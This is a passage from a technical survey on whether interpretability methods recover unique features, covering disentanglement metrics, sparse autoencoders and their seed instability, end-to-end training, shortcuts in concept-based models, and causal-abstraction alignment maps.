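A code can omit a factor without losing information, though. In an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so a code with only temperature and current contains the information in all four quantities. R² and DCI disentanglement detected that a missing factor was redundant when it was a function of one other factor, but none of the scores detected this when the missing factor depended on two others jointly.

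When the code has more entries than there are factors, MCC can also be too low and DCI disentanglement too high. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several entries, for instance by storing its sine and cosine. Every factor was still recoverable, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two entries per factor to 0.65 with ten, because it counts only one entry per factor. They also built codes in which every entry was a linear mixture of all the factors. DCI disentanglement should be low for these codes, but it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of entries grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

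**Correlated factors.** MCC can overstate how well a code recovers correlated factors, even when the numbers of latents and factors match. If a code stores 2z1 + z2 and z1 + 2z2, its MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.95, although the code mixes them in the same way. This could slightly affect the heights-only comparison of additive decoders, where leaving out images with both balls high gives the heights a correlation of about −0.36.

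If a random code has enough entries, some will match a factor by chance. In one test with half as many code entries as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable when a code has more than one entry for every ten samples.

That ratio is only a rough guide. In their analysis, the chance score grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m entries and n samples. This gives about 0.57 for 5 entries and 10 samples, but 0.11 for 500 entries and 1,000 samples, though the ratio is the same. A safer approach, which they also recommend, is to compute the score for random codes with the same numbers of entries, factors and samples, and report it next to the real one. This baseline is especially important for SAEs, because they can have tens of thousands of code entries and researchers may have only a few hundred labelled examples.

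## Sparse autoencoders: many features, few active, and more than one valid code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a linear decoder with far more code entries than outputs, so many codes decode to the same activation. Only the requirement that few entries be active can narrow the choice, and how well it works depends on the dictionary.

### The equations and the TopK rule

For an activation x with N entries, an SAE computes a code z with K entries and a reconstruction x̂:

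z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b′

W is the encoder's matrix, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ sets most of the code's entries to zero. Each column of the dictionary D is an atom, the direction of one feature, so Dz is the sum of the active atoms, weighted by their entries in z. Atoms usually have length 1. Most SAEs train on squared reconstruction error, but end-to-end SAEs train on the language model's output.

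The TopK rule keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it turns (0.3, 4, −1, 2.5) into (0, 4, 0, 2.5). Standard versions also set negative entries to zero, so the decoder can add an atom but never subtract it. Another common design uses a ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty proportional to the sum of the entries' absolute values. TopK limits how many entries are active but not how large they are, and this affects whether separate training runs agree.

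In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M. If the TopK rule were removed, a code could change in at least 3,328 independent ways without changing its reconstruction. The rule still allows about 3 × 10^96 sets of 40 active features.

If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them adds up to zero only when every coefficient is zero, then two different codes with at most k active entries each can't decode to the same activation. If they did, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and decode to zero, so the difference would be zero and the codes would be identical. If some set of 2k atoms is not linearly independent, a combination of them adds up to zero with at least one non-zero coefficient. Moving half of its terms to the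 other side of the equation gives two different codes for one activation, as long as the SAE allows negative entries.

### Three atoms at 120 degrees

Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

They sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three code entries changes nothing. The codes (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) both decode to (1.5, 0.87), and so does every other code of the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t):

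| t | Code | Active entries | Negative entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | (0, −1, −2) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the SAE allows at most two active entries and no negative ones, (2, 1, 0) is the only code left. Every activation in this plane has exactly one permitted code, which we get by taking any code that decodes to the activation and subtracting the code's smallest entry from all three entries.

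If the SAE allows negative entries, (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) are as good as the non-negative code. A researcher would read the three codes quite differently. The non-negative code contains features 1 and 2, (1, 0, −1) contains feature 1 and the opposite of feature 3, and (0, −1, −2) doesn't contain feature 1. An ℓ1 penalty would select (1, 0, −1), which the non-negative rule forbids, so two sensible rules give different unique answers.

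### Restricted isometry and a bound on the difference between codes

Real reconstructions are approximate, so it isn't enough to rule out exact ties. Codes that decode to nearly the same activation must also be close to each other. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, used a condition that ensures this, the restricted isometry property. It requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code v:

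(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

If δ = 0, the atoms in any such code are perpendicular to one another. Now suppose z and z′ each have at most k active entries, both reconstruct x to within e, and the property holds with some δ below 1 for codes with up to 2k active entries.

1. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so √(1 − δ) ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖D(z − z′)‖.
2. Both reconstructions lie within e of x, so they lie within 2e of each other. The offset b′ cancels, which gives ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2e.
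3. Combining the two inequalities gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e / √(1 − δ)

If reconstruction is perfect, the two codes are equal. Nelson and colleagues state the classical property for codes with k active entries, but comparing two codes requires it for 2k active entries, which is what their theorem uses.

The bound can be exact, as it is for the three atoms when each code has one active entry of either sign. Any two of the atoms have a cosine of −0.5, so δ = 0.5. An activation halfway between d₁ and −d₂ is at distance 0.5 from both, so (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) reconstruct it equally well. These codes share no active feature and are 1.41 apart, which is also the value of the bound, 2 × 0.5/√0.5. If codes can have two active entries, the difference between two codes can involve all three atoms. The atoms sum to zero, so no δ below 1 works and there is no bound.

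In a more typical case, an activation has length 1 after subtracting the offset, and an SAE leaves 20% of its squared length unexplained. The reconstruction error e is then about 0.45, so even with perpendicular atoms, the bound on the distance between two codes is 0.89. If each code's entries minimize the error for its chosen atoms, each code also has length 0.89. Two codes with no features in common would be 1.26 apart, which exceeds the bound, but two codes could still point up to 60 degrees apart.

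Checking the property directly is also impractical, because it would mean testing every set of 2k atoms. Checking pairs is easy but can't establish the property here. A standard argument guarantees it for sets of 80 atoms if no pair has a cosine above about 0.013 in absolute value, but with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must reach about 0.033.

### One dictionary with two equally good encoders

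Nelson and colleagues prove that with a bad dictionary, the code is not uniquely determined, however well the SAE reconstructs its input. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder with at most k active entries, there is another continuous, sparse encoder that produces the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs (Theorem 3.2).

A small version with k = 2 uses the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can build any point in the plane, and so can the last two. For example, the codes (7, 7, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 5) both decode to (7, 7). Given an encoder, we can define a second one that builds each of the first encoder's reconstructions from the other pair of atoms. For each activation, the decoder then produces the same output from either encoder's code, so the two encoders have equal loss under any reconstruction loss.

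Forbidding negative entries rules out only some of the alternative codes. Any point between the third and fourth atoms, such as (7, 7), has a non-negative code under both pairs, but writing (1, 0) with the third and fourth atoms would require a negative amount of the fourth. The rival encoder in the theorem may use negative entries, so the result doesn't fully apply to a standard TopK SAE.

The dictionary in the proof is also extreme, because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations, such a decoder could reconstruct only a 40-dimensional slice of the space, and no well-trained SAE would have a dictionary like that. But four atoms close to a common plane are enough to make some codes ambiguous. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in trained SAEs.

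### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. On Llama-3-8B, only about 30% of the features had a close match in another run. At similar sparsity, ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic, arguing that TopK SAEs learn fairly stable dictionaries.

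Nelson and colleagues found two reasons why these findings are less contradictory than they look. Stability depends heavily on the training recipe, and dictionaries can agree much better than codes do. They paired each atom from one run with a similar atom from another. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the paired atoms had an average cosine of 0.813, but the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either was only 0.398. If each run activates 40 features, they share about 23. A researcher who compared only the dictionaries would miss most of this disagreement.

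### An isometry condition on the codes that occur

Nelson and colleagues require isometry only for sets of atoms that occur in the data, because nobody can check every set. Their approximate version combines the active atoms from the codes of two independently chosen activations and requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every code built from those atoms.

They measure this by summing each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in the pool, then averaging the sums. The score is 0 when the atoms are all perpendicular. During training, they add it to the loss as a penalty. Comparing all pairs of activations would take too long, so they apply the penalty only to the 80 largest entries of each code before the TopK step. This selection tends to pick out the atoms most likely to interfere with one another.

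A low score doesn't prove that the condition holds, though, because the score is an average and the condition concerns the worst case. If 80 atoms are all perpendicular except for one exact duplicate, the score is only 2/80 = 0.025, yet the SAE could split an amount between the two duplicates in any proportion without changing the reconstruction. The scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.114 to 0.183.

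Their main positive result, Theorem 3.6, compares two SAEs with separately trained dictionaries. Both must satisfy the approximate condition and have a small reconstruction error on every activation. The data must also be varied enough. For instance, no two features may always appear together, and the amounts of the active features must vary independently enough to reveal each atom. Under these conditions, the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The bound on the difference between the codes is the earlier 2e/√(1 − δ) plus a term for the difference between the dictionaries, and both terms vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

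The theorem applies only when the error is very small. Even with perpendicular atoms and k = 40, the error must be below about 1/150 of a constant that measures how varied the codes are. This constant can't exceed the length of the codes, so the error must be under 1% of that length. By comparison, an SAE that explains 80% of the variance has an error of roughly 45% of the activation's length. The theorem therefore gives conditions that would make codes agree, but doesn't guarantee agreement for SAEs like those in the experiments. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it.

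### The modified SAE and its mixed results

Nelson and colleagues changed a standard TopK SAE in three steps. First, they allowed negative code entries and kept the k entries with the largest absolute values. Second, they added the isometry penalty and called the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE). Third, they increased the encoder from one round to five. Each round combines the previous round's code with the activation and chooses the active entries again, so the encoder can account for overlapping atoms.

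For Pythia-160M, the results were as follows. The code distance is relative to the average length of a code.

| SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active features | Code distance | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| TopK with signed codes | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| iSAE, five-round encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

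Allowing signs accounts for the whole improvement in overlap, from about 23 to about 31 shared features out of 40. The isometry penalty then reduced the overlap. But when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that builds a sparse code by choosing atoms one at a time, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. It also raised the SAE's own overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 on activations from DINOv2, an image model.

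The version with five rounds reconstructs best, but its runs agree on fewer active features than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Its codes from different runs are still closer in distance than TopK's, so the disagreements may mostly involve small entries. On synthetic data made from exact sparse sums of random atoms, the same version reached an overlap of 0.997, against 0.113 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is the main obstacle on real activations, though they say their SAEs could also be too small. Real activations also may not be exact sparse sums.

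An SAE with non-negative codes needs two opposite atoms, d and −d, to represent anything that can vary in both directions, and earlier work found that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. The two atoms cancel when used together, which violates the isometry condition. A signed code needs only one of them, which leaves the other free to represent something else.

But signs also permit more codes, as the three-atom example shows, and they made reconstruction slightly worse on Pythia-160M. Scores also fell on some practical tests. In one, which tries to remove a misleading association from a classifier by setting code entries to zero, the score fell from 0.381 to 0.330 with signed codes and was 0.348 for the iSAE. Nelson and colleagues suggest that zero clearly means "absent" in a non-negative code but is the midpoint between two opposites in a signed one.

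### A dominant direction that each run rebuilds differently

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that runs often agree less on the features that matter most to the language model's predictions than on features overall. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on ten language models and ranked each feature by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set its entry to zero. They counted a feature as shared if some atom in another run had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. In five of the models, 5–11% of the top 50 features were shared, compared with 47–63% of all features.

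The cause is massive activations, very large values in a few entries of the activation at a few positions in the text. They can make one direction, the first principal component, account for nearly all of the variance. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction v accurately, but it can do so in many ways. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v, and take the atoms

d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

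Then 3v = 3d₊ + 3d₋, because the u parts cancel. Another run could use a different perpendicular direction, or atoms at a different angle to v, and reconstruct 3v just as well. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such a signal perfectly, and that two of them can have atoms with almost no similarity. The proof covers the dominant direction in isolation from the rest of the activation.

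This also explains why the unstable features look important. Setting the entry for d₋ to zero changes the reconstruction to 3d₊ = 1.5v + 2.6u, which contains a large amount of u that wasn't in the activation. In four models, removing only the parts of the top features perpendicular to v caused 88–100% of the damage, so most of a feature's apparent importance came from disrupting this cancellation.

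To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the removed part back to the output. They call this a bypass. The table gives the percentage of features shared between runs for five of the ten models:

| Model | Variance along v | All features | All, with bypass | Top 50 | Top 50, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
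| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6 | 44.3 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9 | 58.7 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 61.4 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2 | 68.0 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1 | 60.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The bypass removes most of the disagreement about the top features but leaves the rest of the dictionary about as unstable as before. Across all the models, between a third and a little over half of the features still had no match. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the subspaces spanned by features recur much more reliably than the features themselves. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from dividing the same subspace in different ways.

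The clearest demonstration used a crosscoder, an SAE that reads two activations together and reconstructs both. Delisle and Tan gave it two identical copies of each activation from Pythia-1.4B, so there was no difference for it to find. Runs shared only 2.7% of their top 50 features. Bypassing the direction v in both copies raised this to 91.3%, while bypassing a random direction gave 3.3%. Across the whole dictionary, the percentage of shared features barely changed, from 66.8% to 67.2%.

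An ℓ1 penalty also makes the top features agree. In the example, d₊ and d₋ need coefficients totaling 6 to produce 3v, but an atom pointing along v needs only 3. When codes are non-negative and atoms have length 1, the coefficients must total at least the length of the reconstructed vector, and only atoms pointing exactly along that vector reach this minimum. On GPT-2, adding the penalty to TopK raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and across the whole dictionary from 45.8% to 57.3%, while the number of active features and reconstruction accuracy hardly changed. A much stronger penalty on Pythia-1.4B brought sharing across the whole dictionary to 92.8%, but left more than half of the variance outside v unexplained.

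The size of the problem depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's active values with other values typical of that feature, rather than with zero, 83% of the top 50 were already shared without the bypass. On Pythia-1.4B, the same test gave 27.5% without the bypass and 95.5% with it.

The dominant direction also inflates the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 0.9996 but left 33% of the variance outside v unexplained. If an SAE reconstructs the component along v almost perfectly and v accounts for a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction outside v is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained fraction. For example, if w = 0.99 and 0.2% of the total variance is unexplained, about 20% of the variance outside v is unexplained.

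### Conditions for recovering the true features

Runs that agree could still agree on the wrong features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, ask when an SAE recovers the true ones. In their model, a small network squeezes n non-negative features into an activation with fewer than n entries, and an SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder tries to get them back. They give three conditions:

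- The true features are extremely sparse, so that in the limit a non-zero activation almost always contains just one.
- The encoder uses a sparse activation function such as ReLU or TopK.
- The code has at least as many entries as there are true features.

Under these conditions, one of the best solutions recovers the features. If the code has exactly n entries, that solution is the only best one, except that its entries can be reordered.

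Cui and colleagues also call the conditions necessary, but they support this with individual counterexamples, and the one for sparsity doesn't work as printed. It uses the activation (x₁, x₂ − x₃) and the features (1, 1, 0), which a ReLU encoder recovers correctly. The features (0, 1, 1) would be a valid counterexample, because the second and third cancel and leave an activation of zero, from which no encoder could recover them. However, extreme sparsity isn't necessary for every dictionary. With a known dictionary that satisfies the restricted isometry property, many features can be active at once and still have a unique sparse code, although a simple encoder may fail to find it.

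Cui and colleagues propose a weighted reconstruction loss for cases where the features aren't sparse enough. It gives less weight to activation entries that mix many features, because errors in those entries are less informative about any single feature. The number of features an entry mixes is unknown, so they use its variance as a guide and give more weight to entries that vary more.

They tested this on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. One language model described what activates each feature, and another used the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The weighted loss raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by between 0.8 and 6.9 points on individual layers. This is evidence that the features became more interpretable, but Cui and colleagues didn't compare separate runs, so it doesn't show that the codes came closer to being unique.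 Massive activations give some entries a very high variance, and the weighting might make an SAE concentrate even more on the dominant direction. On the same model, Delisle and Tan improved agreement among the top features by removing that direction.

### Sparse codes for differences between activations

The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues avoids a many-to-one dictionary by encoding the difference between the activations of two texts. If the activations encode concepts linearly, concepts with the same value in both texts cancel out. For "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the code only has to represent the changes in appearance, colour and texture.

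The decoder then needs columns only for the concepts that change in at least one pair. Joshi and colleagues assume that there are no more of these concepts than activation entries and that the decoder is injective on them, so two codes can't produce the same difference. Perfect reconstruction alone would still allow an invertible matrix to mix the concepts, so they also limit the average number of non-zero code entries to the average number of concepts that change.

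Suppose half the pairs change only sarcasm, by a, and half change only hostility, by b. The true codes, (a, 0) and (0, b), have one non-zero entry each. A model that stores the sum and the difference of the two concepts would produce (a, a) and (b, −b), which have two each. A model that stores the sum and hostility would produce (a, 0) and (b, b), which have 1.5 on average. Both averages exceed the limit of 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that, given enough variety in the data, every mixture of concepts exceeds the limit, so only the order and scale of the entries can vary.

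"Enough variety" requires that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the others. If sarcasm and hostility always changed together, the true codes would already have two non-zero entries, and mixing the concepts wouldn't add any. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. If both concepts always changed by the same amount, for example, a single entry could represent both. The theorem allows concepts to be correlated and most of them to change in any given pair.

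In practice, nobody knows how many concepts change, so researchers have to choose the limit. Joshi and colleagues also replace the count of non-zero entries with an ℓ1 limit, because they can't train on a count directly, and their theorem doesn't cover this version. The method recovers only the changes between inputs, so its code can show that one comment is more hostile than another, but not how hostile either is.

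## Methods trained on something other than reconstructing the activation

Some methods train codes to match a network's outputs, a set of labels, the results of interventions, or other codes, rather than to reconstruct the activation. The target determines which inputs may share a code and which wrong codes the loss does not penalize.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's output

An ordinary SAE learns whatever reduces squared error, whether or not the language model uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead inserted the SAE's output into the model and trained on how much the model's predictions changed. They froze the model's own weights and compared three losses, each with an ℓ1 penalty on the code:

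- **Local:** the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.
- **End-to-end:** the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the SAE.
- **End-to-end with later layers:** the same divergence, plus the squared error at the layers after the SAE. The layer that the SAE reads has no reconstruction term.

Let F be the part of the model that comes after the SAE. A perfect end-to-end loss requires F(g(f(x))) = F(x), which is weaker than g(f(x)) = x. The encoder can therefore give x and x′ the same code if and only if they have the same effect on the output, F(x) = F(x′), whereas perfect reconstruction would require x = x′. The decoder can map that code to any activation with the same effect.

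For example, suppose F starts by dividing the activation by its length. The activations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the end-to-end loss is the same whichever one the decoder returns. If the original activation is (3, 4), returning (0.3, 0.4) gives a local loss of 20.25.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, which normalizes its activations before using them. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 features on layer 6, then compared three that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. The last column gives the average length of each SAE's output relative to that of the original activation, excluding the first position in each text.

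| SAE | Active features per position | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the local one, but its outputs were less than a third as long as the original activations and pointed in noticeably different directions. Rescaling the outputs removed much of the error without changing the overall ranking.

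The errors continued through the later layers, where the end-to-end SAE's activations stayed much further from the originals than the local SAE's did. The model was apparently computing similar predictions in a different way. Braun and colleagues had anticipated this, so they added the later-layer terms to the loss. If the next layer's computation is injective, an exact match in its output requires an exact match at the SAE's own layer. In practice the match was only approximate. The later-layer errors became almost the same as the local SAE's, but the reconstruction at layer 6 remained worse.

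The features show the same pattern. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different features, while two runs with either of the other losses learned similar ones. This similarity is only relative, because ordinary SAEs also disagree between seeds under the stricter matching that Delisle and Tan used. The later-layer terms may only make end-to-end SAEs about as consistent between seeds as ordinary SAEs.

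### What an output loss discards

Braun and colleagues regard some of the lost fidelity as an advantage. Their best example involves the direction in layer 10 along which activations vary most. The local SAE had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from this direction, while the SAE with later-layer terms had 2 such features. The latter SAE reproduced the activation's component along this direction almost perfectly at the first position (correlation 0.996), but poorly at other positions (0.262).

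To test whether the predictions depended on the lost information, they replaced this component at all later positions with its value from another text. The predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01. Replacing any of the next 29 directions had a larger effect. So the local SAE was using hundreds of features to represent a quantity that hardly affected the predictions. Delisle and Tan removed a dominant direction like this by hand, whereas the output loss put little pressure on the SAE to represent it.

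The features didn't become harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues scored how well written descriptions predicted the features' activity. Among SAEs that damaged the network's predictions equally, those trained with later-layer terms scored 0.10 higher than local ones at layer 6 and 0.08 higher at layer 2, with no clear difference at layer 10. They also consider the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimize it. They answer that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so training for that directly is reasonable.

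This argument is strongest for explaining the model's predictions on ordinary text and weaker for finding out whether the model's activations encode that it is being tested, which a safety researcher may want to know. If this information doesn't change the model's predictions on the training text, an end-to-end SAE can give the same code to activations with and without it.

Training end-to-end took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training locally. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced this time by training on squared error and adding the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. Karvonen kept squared error in the loss because several sets of later activations can lead to similar outputs, so training on KL alone tends to worsen reconstruction.

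The error that fine-tuning removes seems fairly simple, because a rank-2 correction, which can change the SAE's output in only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gets a similar benefit by adapting the language model to the SAE, though researchers then study a slightly different model from the one they started with. Better predictions don't guarantee better features. Karvonen's fine-tuning of ReLU SAEs improved scores for detecting known concepts but lowered scores for removing a misleading association from a classifier.

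### Wrong concepts that give the right labels

Concept-based models are classifiers with a readable intermediate code. A concept extractor maps an input, such as an image, to concept values, and an inference layer predicts the label from those values alone. Training usually rewards correct labels, so any concepts that lead to correct labels can satisfy the training objective.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use an example with two handwritten digits. The label is whether their sum is odd, and the intended concepts are the digits themselves. But an extractor that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one also gets every label right. For a 7 and a 4, it outputs 1 and 0, whose sum is also odd.

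If the model applies one extractor to both digits and the inference layer is fixed to the correct rule, many extractors give perfect labels. An extractor can map each even digit to any of the five even digits and each odd digit to any of the five odd ones, which allows 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 extractors. Another 9,765,625 map every even digit to an odd one and every odd digit to an even one. Only one of these 19,531,250 extractors identifies every digit correctly.

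Training the model to predict the sum itself can remove the ambiguity completely. Let a(d) be the extractor's reading of digit d. When both images show d, predicting the correct label requires a(d) + a(d) = 2d, so a(d) = d. Bortolotti and colleagues prove a more general version for models that also learn the inference layer. If no deterministic shortcut exists, then within a broad class of models, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and inference layer, up to harmless relabelling.

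Their experimental results are consistent with this. The scores below are F₁ scores, where 1 is perfect. DeepProbLog receives the correct rule in advance, the concept bottleneck model learns its own rule, and the self-explaining network also has a reconstruction penalty.

| Model | Labels, sum | Concepts, sum | Labels, odd or even | Concepts, odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
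| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Shortcuts also make models fail on new combinations. In another test, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on labels for familiar pairs and 0.01 on labels for the missing pairs. Training it on the correct concepts raised its score on the missing pairs only to 0.40, because the inference layer could still be wrong. Training it on both the concepts and the rule raised that score to 0.97.

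### What a reconstruction penalty adds, and why style weakens it

A reconstruction penalty requires a decoder to rebuild the image from the concepts. If the concepts determine the image completely, perfect reconstruction requires the extractor to give different digits different outputs, just as it requires different codes for different activations. This rules out the extractor that outputs only 0 or 1. Of the 19,531,250 extractors counted above, only the 28,800 that are one-to-one remain. Half of these (5! × 5! = 14,400) preserve odd and even, and the other half swap them.

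The remaining extractors permute the digits. One might label every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3. If the inference layer is learned, someone can match the labels to the digits afterwards, so Bortolotti and colleagues don't count a consistent renaming as an error. But users who assume the labels are correct will misread the code. An extractor that processes both images together could also scramble the pairs, so that neither concept corresponds to a single digit.

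The penalty is weaker on real images because it rewards informative codes, which need not encode the digit. Two handwritten 7s can differ in slant, thickness and size, so no decoder can rebuild both from the concept "7" alone. The odd-or-even label only splits the concept's values into two groups of five. If slant accounts for more of the pixel differences than the digit's identity does, the loss may fall further when the values within each group encode slant instead of the digit.

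One remedy is to give the decoder additional style variables. But if these can also encode the digit, the decoder can ignore the concept, as in posterior collapse. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore assume, in their guarantee against merging digits, that the encoder and decoder process concepts and style independently. Training on images alone doesn't enforce this independence.

In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, adding a reconstruction penalty to two other models didn't improve the concepts or the learned rule on the odd-or-even task. Contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered versions of an image similar concepts, did reduce the merging of digits. The self-explaining network merged hardly any digits but still scored only 0.49 on concepts, so keeping concepts distinct isn't enough to make them correct. The researchers suspect that the network's more flexible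 inference layer, not its reconstruction penalty, prevented the merging.

### Invertible maps that align any network with any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose a variable inside the algorithm and train an invertible map, called an alignment map, that turns the network's activation into a code with a block for that variable. They run the network on two inputs, replace the block in one code with the block from the other, map the edited code back to an activation, and run the rest of the network on it. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would output after the same replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that succeed.

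The encoder is an invertible map and the decoder is its exact inverse, so no two codes decode to the same activation. However, every invertible map reconstructs activations perfectly, so perfect reconstruction cannot determine which map is right.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any invertible function, it can align any algorithm with any network. They assume that:

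- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

This is possible because the code can be a pair (v, w), where v is the algorithm's variable and w identifies the entire input. Such a code exists because different inputs have different activations. Replacing v with a different value v′ gives (v′, w), which no real input produces, since the input identified by w has the value v. The map can therefore send (v′, w) to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. If the replacement leaves v unchanged, the network gives its usual answer, which is correct because the network solves the task.

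The freedom comes from codes outside the encoder's range, as with the ordinary reconstruction loss, but here the test uses those codes as evidence. The inverse map can supply the algorithm's answers itself, in which case we learn little from the results about how the network computes them.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and their flexible maps achieved perfect accuracy even on models with random weights. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The theorem assumes that the network can solve the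 task, so it does not cover the results from models that had not yet learned it.

On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, flexible maps scored over 80% on an untrained network. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables had become harder to find in the third layer, but this pattern disappeared with flexible maps. One algorithm that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still not being flexible enough.

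Testing on new data can expose some of these alignments. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that has memorized particular inputs will usually fail such a test, so success on unfamiliar inputs is better evidence than a high score on familiar ones.

Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. On the sentence task, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the 410-million-parameter model learned, which makes them look more faithful. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction also assumes something about how the network stores information, so the experiment can't independently confirm that assumption.

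### Spurious pathways under linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false alignments. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and moving the activation along the other changes the output.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (d, s). The first is −1 for a sentence about a man and 1 for a sentence about a woman. The second controls the next verb, which is singular when s is below −1 and plural when it is above 1. Both sentences have a singular subject, so s = −2 in each, and the network never uses d to choose the verb. Now take the linear map

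z1 = d + s/2 and z2 = d

Its inverse is d = z2 and s = 2(z1 − z2). The results are:

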